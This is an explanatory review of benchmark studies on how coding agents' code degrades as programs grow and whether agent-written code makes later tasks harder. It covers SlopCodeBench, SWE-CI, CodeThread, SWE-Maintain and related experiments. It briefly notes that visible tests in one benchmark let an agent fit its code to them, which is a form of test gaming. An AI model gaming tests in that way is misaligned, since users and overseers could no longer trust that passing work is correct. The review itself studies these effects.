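### What happened as the programs grew

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models with a plain prompt. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Most of the extra verbosity was duplication, which grew by 96%, while the density of flagged patterns barely changed.

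In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a command-line tool for managing computing resources. Its first version used Python's standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth checkpoint, the agent had replaced this with a loop of its own that contained two branches for each of seven options, as in this simplified version:

```python
elif word == "--role":
    role = words[i + 1]
    i += 2
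elif word.startswith("--role="):
    role = word.removeprefix("--role=")
    i += 1
```

One helper function could have handled all seven. The main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity from 13 to 92.

The average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2 times from the start of a problem to the end, although the agents changed a smaller share of the program each time. Tangled code may have contributed, but a longer program also takes more reading, and later specifications may be harder. Most agents in *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) scored 22 to 40 points higher when they extended a reference program than when they built on their own work, a hint that the quality of the agent's own code affects later results. However, an agent's own program may already lack features from earlier rounds, and weaker agents in that benchmark often missed early requirements. The gap therefore reflects both code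 that is hard to extend and code that is already wrong.

No agent in *SlopCodeBench* solved any problem from beginning to end. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of checkpoints on the strict score, which requires every test to pass, including those from earlier checkpoints. One early mistake can therefore make an agent fail every later checkpoint. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% when only the tests for the current checkpoint counted.

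Newer models have hardly improved on the strict score. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a public leaderboard, includes these runs:

| Model | Effort setting | Strict score | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
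| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

GPT-6 Astra's best run beats GPT-5.5 by three checkpoints out of 196. Both models tested at two effort settings wrote less eroded and less verbose code at the higher setting, so part of the erosion and verbosity may reflect how much work an agent puts in. The leaderboard gives averages for whole runs, so it does not show whether newer models decline more slowly. It also does not identify the prompt used in each run, and some of its older rows match runs in which the researchers had asked for cleaner code.

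### Comparison with human projects

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks. They sampled up to 30 commits from the history of each:

| Measure | Human repositories | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Average erosion | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 68% | 75.5% |
| Share in which erosion rose | 53% | 77% |
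| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0022 | 0.0144 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0053 | 0.0264 |

The growth rates are measured over very different steps. An agent's step is a checkpoint, which adds features to a young program, while a human step runs from one sampled commit to the next and could cover anything from a small fix to years of work. The share of projects that got worse is a fairer comparison, and by that measure agents and humans differ clearly in erosion but modestly in verbosity.

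A high verbosity score is not always a fault. The Transformers library, a widely used machine-learning project, scores 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, largely because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

### Asking for cleaner code

The plain prompt told agents to meet the specification fully and added, "That is all you need to do," which could itself discourage tidying. Orlanski and colleagues therefore tried two other prompts, mainly on three GPT models. The "anti-slop" prompt listed faults to avoid, such as huge functions, heavy nesting and unnecessary checks. The "plan-first" prompt asked the agent to plan, write a simple solution, make sure it was correct and then refactor it.

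The paper describes the size of the effect in different ways. Its abstract says that the prompts reduced initial verbosity and erosion "by up to a third", while the main text gives maximum reductions of 34.8% for verbosity and 62.3% for erosion. The averages over whole runs support the larger figure for erosion:

| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Strict score | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
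| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plain | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | $0.73 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | $0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Plain | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |
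| GPT-5.5 | Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | $1.61 |

The anti-slop prompt reduced verbosity by about a third and erosion by 34% to 58%. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had less erosion than the average human repository.

The code still got worse at about the same rate, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt was the only exception and ended with cleaner code than it began with.

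The wording of the anti-slop prompt may partly explain this. From the second checkpoint on, it included an instruction to focus only on adding the new features, which discourages reworking old code in the way that would stop the decline. But the plan-first prompt had no such restriction and called for refactoring every time, and it did not stop the decline either.

### What hidden tests rule out

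The tests in *SlopCodeBench* are hidden from the agent, so the growing erosion does not come from fitting code to visible tests, unlike some of the failures in *SpecBench*. The agent could still be fitting its code to the examples in the specification. It might also lack the skill to write cleaner code, be following a habit from training, or not know what the next checkpoint will require.

Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, provide good evidence about skill. They ran four newer models on 35 of the problems. Whenever an agent changed its code, some runs gave it a general reminder to keep its functions readable and easy to test. Other runs added a list of the functions it had just changed that had a complexity above 6. The effects on erosion at the final checkpoint were:

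| Model | Effect of the reminder | Erosion with the reminder | Further effect of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −0.202 | 0.430 | −0.428 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −0.180 | 0.530 | −0.529 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.383 | 0.046 | −0.045 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.133 | 0.696 | −0.692 |

With the list, erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint, and 94% to 97% of the listed functions ended up within the limit. The agents clearly could write simpler functions. The experiment did not test the separate skill of choosing a design at the first checkpoint that will suit the fifth.

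Some of the improvement came from splitting functions, as happened with `apply_discounts`. Chapados and colleagues merged each helper function that the program used only once back into the function that called it, then recalculated erosion. For three of the models, only 8% to 18% of the reduction in erosion remained. These models wrote 14% to 21% fewer branches in total, so the change was not purely cosmetic. The list had no detectable effect on the share of hidden tests that the programs passed.

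The list almost eliminated erosion, even though it describes only the present code. As with static-analysis warnings, penalising erosion within the episode would help only if erosion predicts later problems. But Orlanski and colleagues found almost no correlation between erosion and the pass rate at the next checkpoint.

Claude Haiku 5.5 needed only the general reminder to remove most of its erosion. This looks like a habit, since the model could write simpler code but did not do so unprompted. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes two flaws in training that might produce a habit of writing too much. Reward models trained on human preferences tend to favour longer answers, and GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, has a bias that lengthens answers, especially wrong ones. Nobody has directly studied how either flaw affects code quality. If the reward or the algorithm does cause verbose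 code, a short horizon need not be involved.

The remaining possible explanation is that the agents lacked information about later requirements. The first specification for the code-search tool required it to support only Python. Each search rule could include a list of languages, although "python" was the only permitted entry, so an experienced programmer might have guessed that more would follow. But preparing for other languages would have been wasted effort if none had come, so an agent that writes a simple Python-only loop may be making a reasonable bet. Researchers could test this explanation by showing some agents all the specifications at the start. If those agents' code stayed clean, the others had lacked information, but if it eroded just as quickly, skill or habit would be the better explanation.

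### Months of real project history

*SWE-CI* (March 2026) starts from programs that people wrote. Chen and colleagues selected 100 stretches of history from 68 Python repositories. Each runs from an older version of a project to a newer one, an average of 233 days and 71 commits later. The agent starts with the older version and has up to 20 rounds to make it pass the newer version's tests.

Two agents, normally running the same model, share the work. In each round, the "architect" studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and the "programmer" changes the code to meet them. The programmer is allowed to read the tests but not run them. Unlike in *SlopCodeBench*, the tests are visible, so an agent could fit its code to them.

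Let n₀ be the number of tests that the older version passes, n* the number that the newer version passes, and nᵢ the number that the agent's code passes after round i. The score for the round is:

- aᵢ = (nᵢ − n₀) ÷ (n* − n₀), if nᵢ is at least n₀
- aᵢ = (nᵢ − n₀) ÷ n₀, if nᵢ is lower

If the older version passes 80 tests and the newer one 100, an agent that reaches 90 scores 0.5, and one that drops to 60 scores −0.25. The overall result, called EvoScore, is a weighted average over N rounds:

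EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺa_N) ÷ (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

Every round counts equally when γ is 1. Values above 1 give later rounds more weight, and values below 1 give earlier rounds more weight. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 in all three rounds of a task, and another scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. With γ = 1, the first agent wins by 0.60 to 0.57. With γ = 2, the second wins by 0.67 to 0.60.

Most models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without causing a regression. This standard is demanding because a single regression in any round is enough to fail it. An agent with a 7% chance of a regression in each round would get through 20 rounds without one only 23% of the time. The programmer also could not run the tests, which would normally reveal many regressions before submission.

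The agents' successful solutions changed fewer lines than the human ones and scored lower on the Maintainability Index, which combines several traditional measures of code. Chen and colleagues conclude that models seem to make the smallest change that completes the immediate task, without investing in the program's structure. The horizon explanation predicts this behavior. But the researchers had told the models to make only necessary changes and not to widen the scope of the work, so the models may have kept their patches small just because they were following instructions.

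### Do the changes in ranking reflect training?

The rankings shift when γ changes, and Chen and colleagues tentatively attribute these shifts to companies' training strategies. If they are right, some companies may already train for long-term results.

This pattern is weak evidence for the conjecture because it reversed between versions of the paper. An earlier version, with 18 models, described the MiniMax, DeepSeek and GPT models as favouring long-term gains, and the Kimi and GLM models as leaning towards the short term. The later version, with 20 models, described all five families the opposite way. Either the results or the researchers' reading of them changed.

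Even a stable pattern could have other causes. In the three-round example, the second agent moves ahead when γ rises because it starts slowly and gets further, but its scores don't measure how well it organised the code. It may have tackled difficult requirements first, or kept finding solutions after the other agent had stopped finding them. All the tests come from one fixed target, so the later rounds mostly contain whatever was too hard to finish earlier. Chen and colleagues found that agents made most of their progress in the first four rounds, and that weaker models tended to use all 20 rounds without finishing. Differences in skill could therefore change the rankings.

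Models from one company may also behave alike because they share training data, or because they work equally well or badly with iFlow CLI, the program that ran the agents. Training partly causes both, but neither shows that a company rewarded its models for long-term results.

A better test would use the same architect for every model and repeat each task several times, to see whether the changes in ranking exceed chance. Researchers could then train two copies of one model, one scored on each round alone and the other scored on later rounds as well. If the conjecture is right, the second copy should do better relative to the first as γ rises.

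### Long evaluations of finished models

Both benchmarks measure agents over a long horizon without training them over one. We would expect the decline in quality from models trained on isolated tasks, but the decline does not show that scoring later work during training would prevent it.

The prompting experiment gives a rough idea of what such a score would favour. Neither quality prompt raised any of the three models' strict scores, and both raised costs every time. GPT-5.5 produced more than twice as much erosion with the plain prompt as with the anti-slop prompt, but with the plain prompt it also passed more checkpoints for less money. Rewarding whole *SlopCodeBench* runs for passing the hidden tests at low cost would therefore favour the more eroded code.

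A correct but eroded function would pass a perfect check of present behaviour and, judging by these figures, might also go unpenalised over a horizon of three to eight checkpoints. Clean code may need longer than that for its benefits to outweigh the extra work, or the prompts may have distracted the agents from the specification. Erosion and verbosity may also be poor measures of what makes code hard to extend.

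Training over the full sequence would be more conclusive, but expensive. One pass through the 36 problems cost $296 with GPT-5.5. A pass with eight attempts at each problem, as in Mehta and colleagues' training, would cost about $2,400 at the same prices. The reward for a good first design would also arrive up to seven checkpoints later, mixed with the effects of every decision in between. A developer could separate these effects by running several continuations from each first version and averaging their later scores, but this would multiply the cost again.

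## Does agent-written code make the next task harder?

When an agent fails late in *SlopCodeBench*, the cause could be its own tangled code or a harder checkpoint. Two studies from 2026 separate these possibilities by giving an agent the same task twice, once starting from human-written code and once from agent-written code. In one study, agents did worse on agent-written code even though it passed the same tests as the human version. In the other, the disadvantage disappeared when the agent-written code passed all the earlier tests.

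Both results bear on the perfect-check question. Two versions that pass the same tests get the same score now, so a difference in success on later tasks could be the later harm that a short horizon leaves out. But tests are not a perfect check, so the difference could also come from an error they did not detect.

### Emptying functions and refilling them

CodeThread, the method that *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* introduced in June 2026, turns an ordinary benchmark task into two steps:

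1. The researchers take a task that comes with a real project, a bug report or feature request, a human fix and tests. They delete the bodies of the functions that the task concerns and keep only their names and parameters. A language model describes what the missing functions should do, and an agent writes them again from that description.
2. An agent receives the original bug report and tries to fix the problem. In the "human-then-agent" condition it starts from the original functions, and in the "agent-then-agent" condition it starts from the rewritten ones.

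Suppose a project's `working_days` function counts weekdays correctly but ignores public holidays, and the benchmark task is to add them. An agent would first rewrite the function, still without holidays. An agent would then add holidays separately to the human-written version and to the rewritten one.

The researchers used a rewritten version only if it passed every test of existing behaviour and failed every test of the later task. In the example, the rewritten version had to count ordinary weeks correctly and get every holiday test wrong. Without the second requirement, an agent that happened to handle holidays in the first task would have a head start on the later one.

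The study drew on 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks in ten programming languages. Each model made one attempt per condition. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when an agent built on agent code instead of human code. It covers only the tasks that passed the filter for all four models:

| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
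| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Success fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The average drop, weighted by the number of tasks, is about 5.5 points. Three of the models account for all of it, because GPT-5's gains and losses almost exactly cancel out.

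The FeatBench figures come from only 16 shared tasks, so GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points represents two tasks and Claude's gain of 6.2 represents one. GLM's drop of 13.1 points on SWE-bench Pro is more reliable because that benchmark supplied many more tasks. SWE-bench Pro tasks also involve larger changes, often across several files. Across all the benchmarks, the average drop was 8.2 points for refactoring and 4.1 for bug fixes.

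In 454 cases, a model solved a task when starting from human code but not from agent code, or the reverse. Human code was the better starting point in 64.3% of these cases. If the author of the code made no difference, the split should be about even, so human code seems to have an advantage. But a model can also solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next with nothing changed. The researchers did not run the same condition twice, so it is unclear how many of the 454 cases were due to chance.

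### What predicted failure on agent code

To find out what distinguished the cases where human code did better, the researchers fitted a statistical model to 405 of the 454 cases. An odds ratio above 1 means that a feature made it more likely that only the attempt on human code succeeded:

| Feature | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's first version checks inputs or handles errors differently | 1.83 | 1.15 to 2.92 |
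| Second patch has more lines on agent code | 1.88 | 1.02 to 3.46 |
| Other models usually solve the task | 1.42 | 1.12 to 1.78 |
| First version has higher cyclomatic complexity | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| First version has higher cognitive complexity | 1.00 | 0.67 to 1.48 |
| First version has higher Halstead volume | 1.03 | 0.69 to 1.53 |
| First version has more lines | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |

None of the four standard measures of the first version predicted which starting point would do better. These included cognitive complexity, which gives extra weight to nested branches, and Halstead volume, which measures size by counting operators and the values they act on. The length of the second patch did predict this, but it may be a symptom of the agent's difficulty rather than a cause, and the second patch did not exist yet when the first version was submitted.

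Tests can easily miss differences in input checks and error handling. In one C program, the human version of `clusterManagerMoveSlot` returned zero when a step failed, which signalled the calling code to stop. The agent's version searched the error message for certain words and, if it found them, printed the error and carried on. The agent kept this behaviour during the later task, which caused a test to fail. In another project, the human function rejected a call with two lists, while the agent's version accepted the lists and built a result from them.

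The researchers call the two starting versions functionally equivalent because they pass the same tests. These examples show that some pairs already behaved differently, so a perfect check of present behaviour could have told them apart.

However, this does not explain most of the failures. In 262 cases, only human code led to success and the agent's first version differed from it by more than style. A language model traced the failing test to that difference in 54 of these cases (20.6%) and judged the failure unrelated to it in 74.4%.

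Many of the unrelated failures may be due to chance. Agent code was the better starting point in about 162 cases. If all of these were chance, we would expect chance to favour human code about as often, which would leave about 130 of human code's 292 wins to explain. The 54 traced failures would be roughly two-fifths of those 130. The rest could come from code that is harder to change or from causes nobody has identified.

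### Three changes in a row

In October 2026, Pan and colleagues published a benchmark called SWE-Maintain, which uses real changes to a project instead of rewritten functions. It contains 100 episodes from the histories of 50 Python repositories. Each episode has three changes, called events, in their original order, such as a bug fix followed by two new features. Every event has a short instruction and hidden tests.

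The researchers replayed the developers' own patches for each episode and kept the episode only if the tests from earlier events still passed. They retired tests in the few cases where developers had deliberately changed the behaviour. If an earlier test fails during an evaluation, the cause is therefore something the agent did or failed to do.

An agent attempts the second and third events both from code containing the developers' patches for the preceding events and from code containing its own patches. The instruction, model and tests are the same, and the agent has no memory of its previous work, so only the inherited code differs. The researchers tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with each of two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. This gave 1,996 pairs of attempts at later events.

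At the first event, both attempts start from identical code, so any difference must be chance. The attempts that went on to use the agent's own code were 1.8 points ahead. At later events, all ten combinations of system and model solved fewer new tasks when working on their own code, and the average gap grew from 4.0 points at the second event to 7.2 at the third.

The full results use two measures. The strict measure requires all the tests from the current and earlier events to pass, while the other counts only the new task:

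| Later events | Number | Strict success on developers' code | Strict success on agent's own code | Strict difference | New-task difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Agent's code already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Agent's code passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| The same, without tasks already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

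In 68% of the later events, the agent's own code failed an earlier test before work on the new task began. The strict measure was bound to give low scores in these events, since an agent could succeed only by also repairing a fault that nobody had mentioned. But agents also solved the new task itself less often. These events accounted for about nine-tenths of the new tasks lost by building on agent code.

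Where the agent's code passed the earlier tests and had not already solved the new task, the strict difference was 2.7 points in favor of the agent's code (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1). Pan and colleagues conclude that the agent's code was as good a starting point as the developers', and that any disadvantage is at most half a point. That limit applies only to the strict measure. For the new task alone, the interval is −3.8 to +1.6, so a modest disadvantage remains possible. The strict result is higher because agents were less likely to break earlier tests when working on their own code.

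### How one inherited error spread

The project `unidiff` reads patch files, which list the lines that a change adds and removes. At the first event, Claude Code with DeepSeek V4 Flash had to add a function that reads a patch from a string. The existing code took its input one line at a time, as it would from a file.

The developers wrapped the string in `StringIO`, which makes it behave like a file. The agent split it with `splitlines`. The two approaches give slightly different results:

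```python
from io import StringIO

text = "first\nsecond\n"
list(StringIO(text))   # ["first\n", "second\n"]
text.splitlines()      # ["first", "second"]
```

The agent's approach loses the character that marks the end of each line, and its function failed the hidden tests. The agent never saw those tests, so the error stayed in the project.

The next event required the project's main `PatchSet` object to accept a string directly. On the developers' code, the agent used `StringIO` and succeeded. On its own code, it read its earlier function, copied the `splitlines` approach and failed for the same reason.

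The agent's code was short and simple, but wrong. A good test would have rejected it at the first event, before any later task. Someone who saw only the second failure might wrongly conclude that the code was hard to extend.

### Why the two studies disagree

The closest comparison is between agent code that passes the existing tests in each study. Building on such code lowered success by about 5.5 points in CodeThread and raised it by 2.7 in SWE-Maintain. Several differences in design could contribute:

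| | CodeThread | SWE-Maintain |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's first job | Rewrite deleted functions | Make a real change |
| Agent code included | Only versions that pass the filter | All, later grouped by test results |
| Size of later human fix | Average of 3.3 files | Median of one file and 17 lines |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7, MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Steps | 2 | 3 |

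CodeThread's rewritten functions have to fit into a project that people built around the originals. Other parts of the project may rely on an exception or a return value that isn't in the description. If the agent's version behaves differently, the next agent runs into a mismatch even if the code is well organised. SWE-Maintain has a similar problem, because its later tests come from a history in which developers built on their own patches. But its agents at least began with a working project and changed a small part of it.

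Larger tasks also give an agent more chances to run into such mismatches. Three of the four models in CodeThread had substantial drops on SWE-bench Pro, where the average fix changes more than ten functions. Half of SWE-Maintain's repositories have fewer than 1,750 lines of Python, so an agent can read much of the project before starting.

The results also depend on which models are tested. CodeThread would have found no overall drop if it had tested only GPT-5. Nobody has run either study's models on the other's tasks, so we cannot tell how much of the disagreement comes from the models.

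SWE-Maintain's groups are also not random samples. An agent's code is more likely to pass the earlier tests in episodes that suit the agent, and the later tasks in those episodes tend to be easy for it too. When agents started from the developers' code, they met the strict standard in 54.3% of the events where their own code had passed the earlier tests, compared with 23.7% where it had failed. The finding of no disadvantage therefore applies to the easier third of the benchmark. Awkward code might matter more on hard tasks, but the agent's code had usually failed a test before reaching those.

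A third benchmark, *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026), found a larger gap than either study. It linked 304 real bug fixes from 54 Python projects into 100 chains and tested seven models. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the earlier fixes in the chain came from developers, and 36.5% when they came from the agent itself. The two rates were almost the same for the first bug in a chain, as we would expect, because both attempts start from the same code.

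Jin and colleagues selected chains of overlapping fixes, so an early mistake was likely to matter later. They did not separate agent code that already failed tests from agent code that passed, so their 22-point gap is more comparable to SWE-Maintain's 14 points than to its +2.7.

They also examined 663 failures on the second and third bugs in a chain. In 48% of them, the same model had fixed the bug when starting from the developers' code. Some of these cases must be due to chance, since each attempt ran only once. Where the researchers could trace the failure to a particular file, the earlier fix had usually changed too little. In one chain, the developers' fix covered five files, but the agent edited only the two named in the bug report. Fixes that changed too little outnumbered those that changed too much by about nine to one.

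### Deferred cost or an error that was already there?

These results suggest that when agent-written code seems to make later tasks harder, the cause is often an error the code already contained, which the checks missed or nobody repaired. In SWE-Maintain, the whole net loss on the strict measure came from events where the agent's code had already failed a test. In CodeThread, differences in how the code behaved predicted failure, while its complexity and length did not. The incomplete fixes in *ChainSWE* often left out something that later work needed.

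If this reading is right, better checks on each task would prevent much of the trouble in later tasks, even with a short horizon. A developer could start by running all earlier tests after every change. Even when agents in SWE-Maintain started from the developers' code, they solved the new task but broke an earlier test in about 12% of events. More tests of invalid inputs and error messages would catch some of the differences in CodeThread.

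But a present error does not always mean that the reward was misspecified. In 28% of the inherited failures, the agent had not produced a valid change at the earlier event, and any reward based on the hidden tests would already give such an attempt zero. At the first event, the best combination of system and model solved only about half of the tasks, so a lack of skill probably explains many of the inherited failures.

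Some inherited failures may not be errors. In 26% of them, the tests used a name that was missing from the agent's code or called a function in a way that the code did not support, and the instruction may have left those choices open. Pan and colleagues therefore looked separately at failures where the code ran but gave the wrong result. Agents still solved 4.4 percentage points fewer new tasks in these cases, so these mismatches cannot explain the whole loss.

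The best evidence that agent-written code makes the next task harder is CodeThread's average drop of 5.5 points, even though both versions of the code passed the same tests. Undetected errors explain part of the drop, but the researchers could not explain most of the individual failures, so hard-to-change code remains a possible cause.

In one SWE-Maintain episode, an agent's fix seems to have made a later task harder. The agent had to make a scheduling library called `parse_crontab` work with Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The developers defined `xrange` once for the whole file, as another name for `range`. The agent changed only the places where the old name caused trouble at the time. Both versions passed the tests for this event and the next one. By the third event, the file contained newer code from the project's history that used `xrange`. That code worked with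 the developers' version, but with the agent's version 8 of 10 tests failed because `xrange` was not defined.

This could count as short-sighted work by the agent, since a single definition protected the whole file. But the newer code was written for the developers' version. Anyone writing it for the agent's version would have seen the error immediately and used `range`. The failure is therefore stronger evidence about combining two histories than about how hard the agent's code was to change.

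Both studies could also miss problems that rarely affect later tasks. Suppose that one later task in twenty changes the shop's tax rules, and that the five copies of the calculation cut an agent's success rate on that task from 54% to 27%. The average success rate over all later tasks would fall by only 1.35 percentage points, a drop that SWE-Maintain's interval for new tasks does not rule out. With only two later events per episode, many design problems would never come up, even if they would cause serious trouble over several years.

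### When people do the later work

Agents did all the later work in these experiments, and people may struggle with different things than agents do. For example, an agent can read five copies of a function in seconds, while a programmer who finds one copy may not know that the other four exist.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether code written with an AI assistant is harder for other people to extend, in an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. The first group added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. New participants then each received one of these programs at random and extended it without AI. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups of programs in completion time or in the quality of the resulting code. They ran the experiment in late 2024, when assistants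 mostly completed lines of code or answered questions, so people had more control over the design than they do when an agent writes a whole patch.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) also shows the effect of initial correctness. People who wrote code with an agent and then extended it alone did better than people who had worked without one. But they did worse once the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the first version. The agent had helped by giving them a more correct program to build on, but they understood their code less well. They understood it better when the agent had written simpler code, which suggests a benefit of simplicity that experiments that test only agents would miss.

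*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests in real projects for 90 days. The projects reversed 11.5% of the pull requests by people, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin. None of the five agents in the study created significantly more follow-up work per changed line than people did.

That last measure favours large changes. It is the number of later commits to the file that a pull request changed most, divided by the size of the pull request. Five later commits give a score of 10 per 100 lines after a 50-line change, but only 1 after a 500-line change. The median pull request changed 495 lines for Claude Code and 52 for people. The raw number of later commits differed much less, and was lower for Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor than for people.

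People also chose which tasks to give to which agent, so Kraishan cannot separate code quality from task difficulty. When a change is reversed within 90 days, the reason is probably more often that it did not work than that it was hard to extend. The data end in July 2025, so they do not cover the current agents.

### Do erosion and verbosity predict later trouble?

Researchers seldom test whether measures such as *SlopCodeBench*'s erosion (complexity concentrated in a few functions) and verbosity (wasteful or duplicated code) predict how the next task will go. The review *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026) found that studies typically infer maintainability from features of the code, such as code smells, instead of observing later maintenance.

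Neither CodeThread nor SWE-Maintain calculated erosion or verbosity, but both included related measures. Erosion is based on cyclomatic complexity, which did not predict failure in CodeThread. SWE-Maintain examined six properties of the agent's earlier changes, including complexity and extra lines. None predicted the 36 cases in which an agent succeeded only on the developers' code, but a moderate effect could easily be missed with so few cases.

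In 53 cases, the agent succeeded on its own code but not on the developers'. This was more likely when the agent's earlier change was simpler than the developers' change. Agents also did better, and used fewer tokens, when their earlier change had touched functions that the next task needed. The researchers found four significant results in 24 comparisons, and about one would be expected by chance.

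*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) tests the effect of structure more directly by changing only how the code is written. The researchers created cleaner and messier versions of six projects, and both versions of each project passed the same tests. In the messier versions of some projects, agents had copied logic, merged small functions into large ones and added dead code. The researchers then ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 33 tasks, ten times for each version.

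The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code, so cleanliness did not improve its pass rate. But on the cleaner code, the agent used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often. The researchers work for SonarSource, which sells the analysis tool they used to define cleanliness.

The effect on token use depended on the task. In a Java project, the cleaner version replaced two functions of several hundred lines each with smaller, named ones, and the agent used 35% fewer input tokens. In another project, the clean-up added small functions around a complicated piece of code without simplifying it, and the agent used 8% more. Splitting functions can greatly reduce erosion, as in the `apply_discounts` example, but it does not always reduce the tokens an agent needs for the next task.

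Input token use also varied between repeated attempts at the same task, with the highest count typically about 2.5 times the lowest. An average reduction of 7% is small beside that variation, but it could still matter over a long project.

There is some evidence that poor structure causes errors as well as extra work. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked models to refactor 5,000 short Python programs that had passed their tests. Five medium-sized models broke 15% to 31% fewer programs when the original code had a high score on CodeHealth, a measure based on code smells. The difference was not significant for Claude Sonnet 4.5, alone or in Claude Code, but the researchers tested that model on only 1,000 programs. Even for the medium-sized models, combining CodeHealth with program size and the model's own uncertainty predicted broken programs only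 slightly better than chance.

Structure may therefore matter more to weaker models, or to any model when the program is large enough. The comparisons in CodeThread average three or four rewritten functions per task, which leaves little room for erosion. Nobody has yet taken a badly eroded program, such as those at the end of *SlopCodeBench*, cleaned up a copy without changing its behaviour, and given both versions to an agent for the next ten tasks.

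For now, a penalty on erosion or verbosity would mainly reward code that is cheaper for agents to work on and perhaps easier for people to understand. There is better evidence that checking error handling, unusual inputs and all the earlier tests helps later tasks succeed. This is also a reason to be cautious about maintainers' objections to style.
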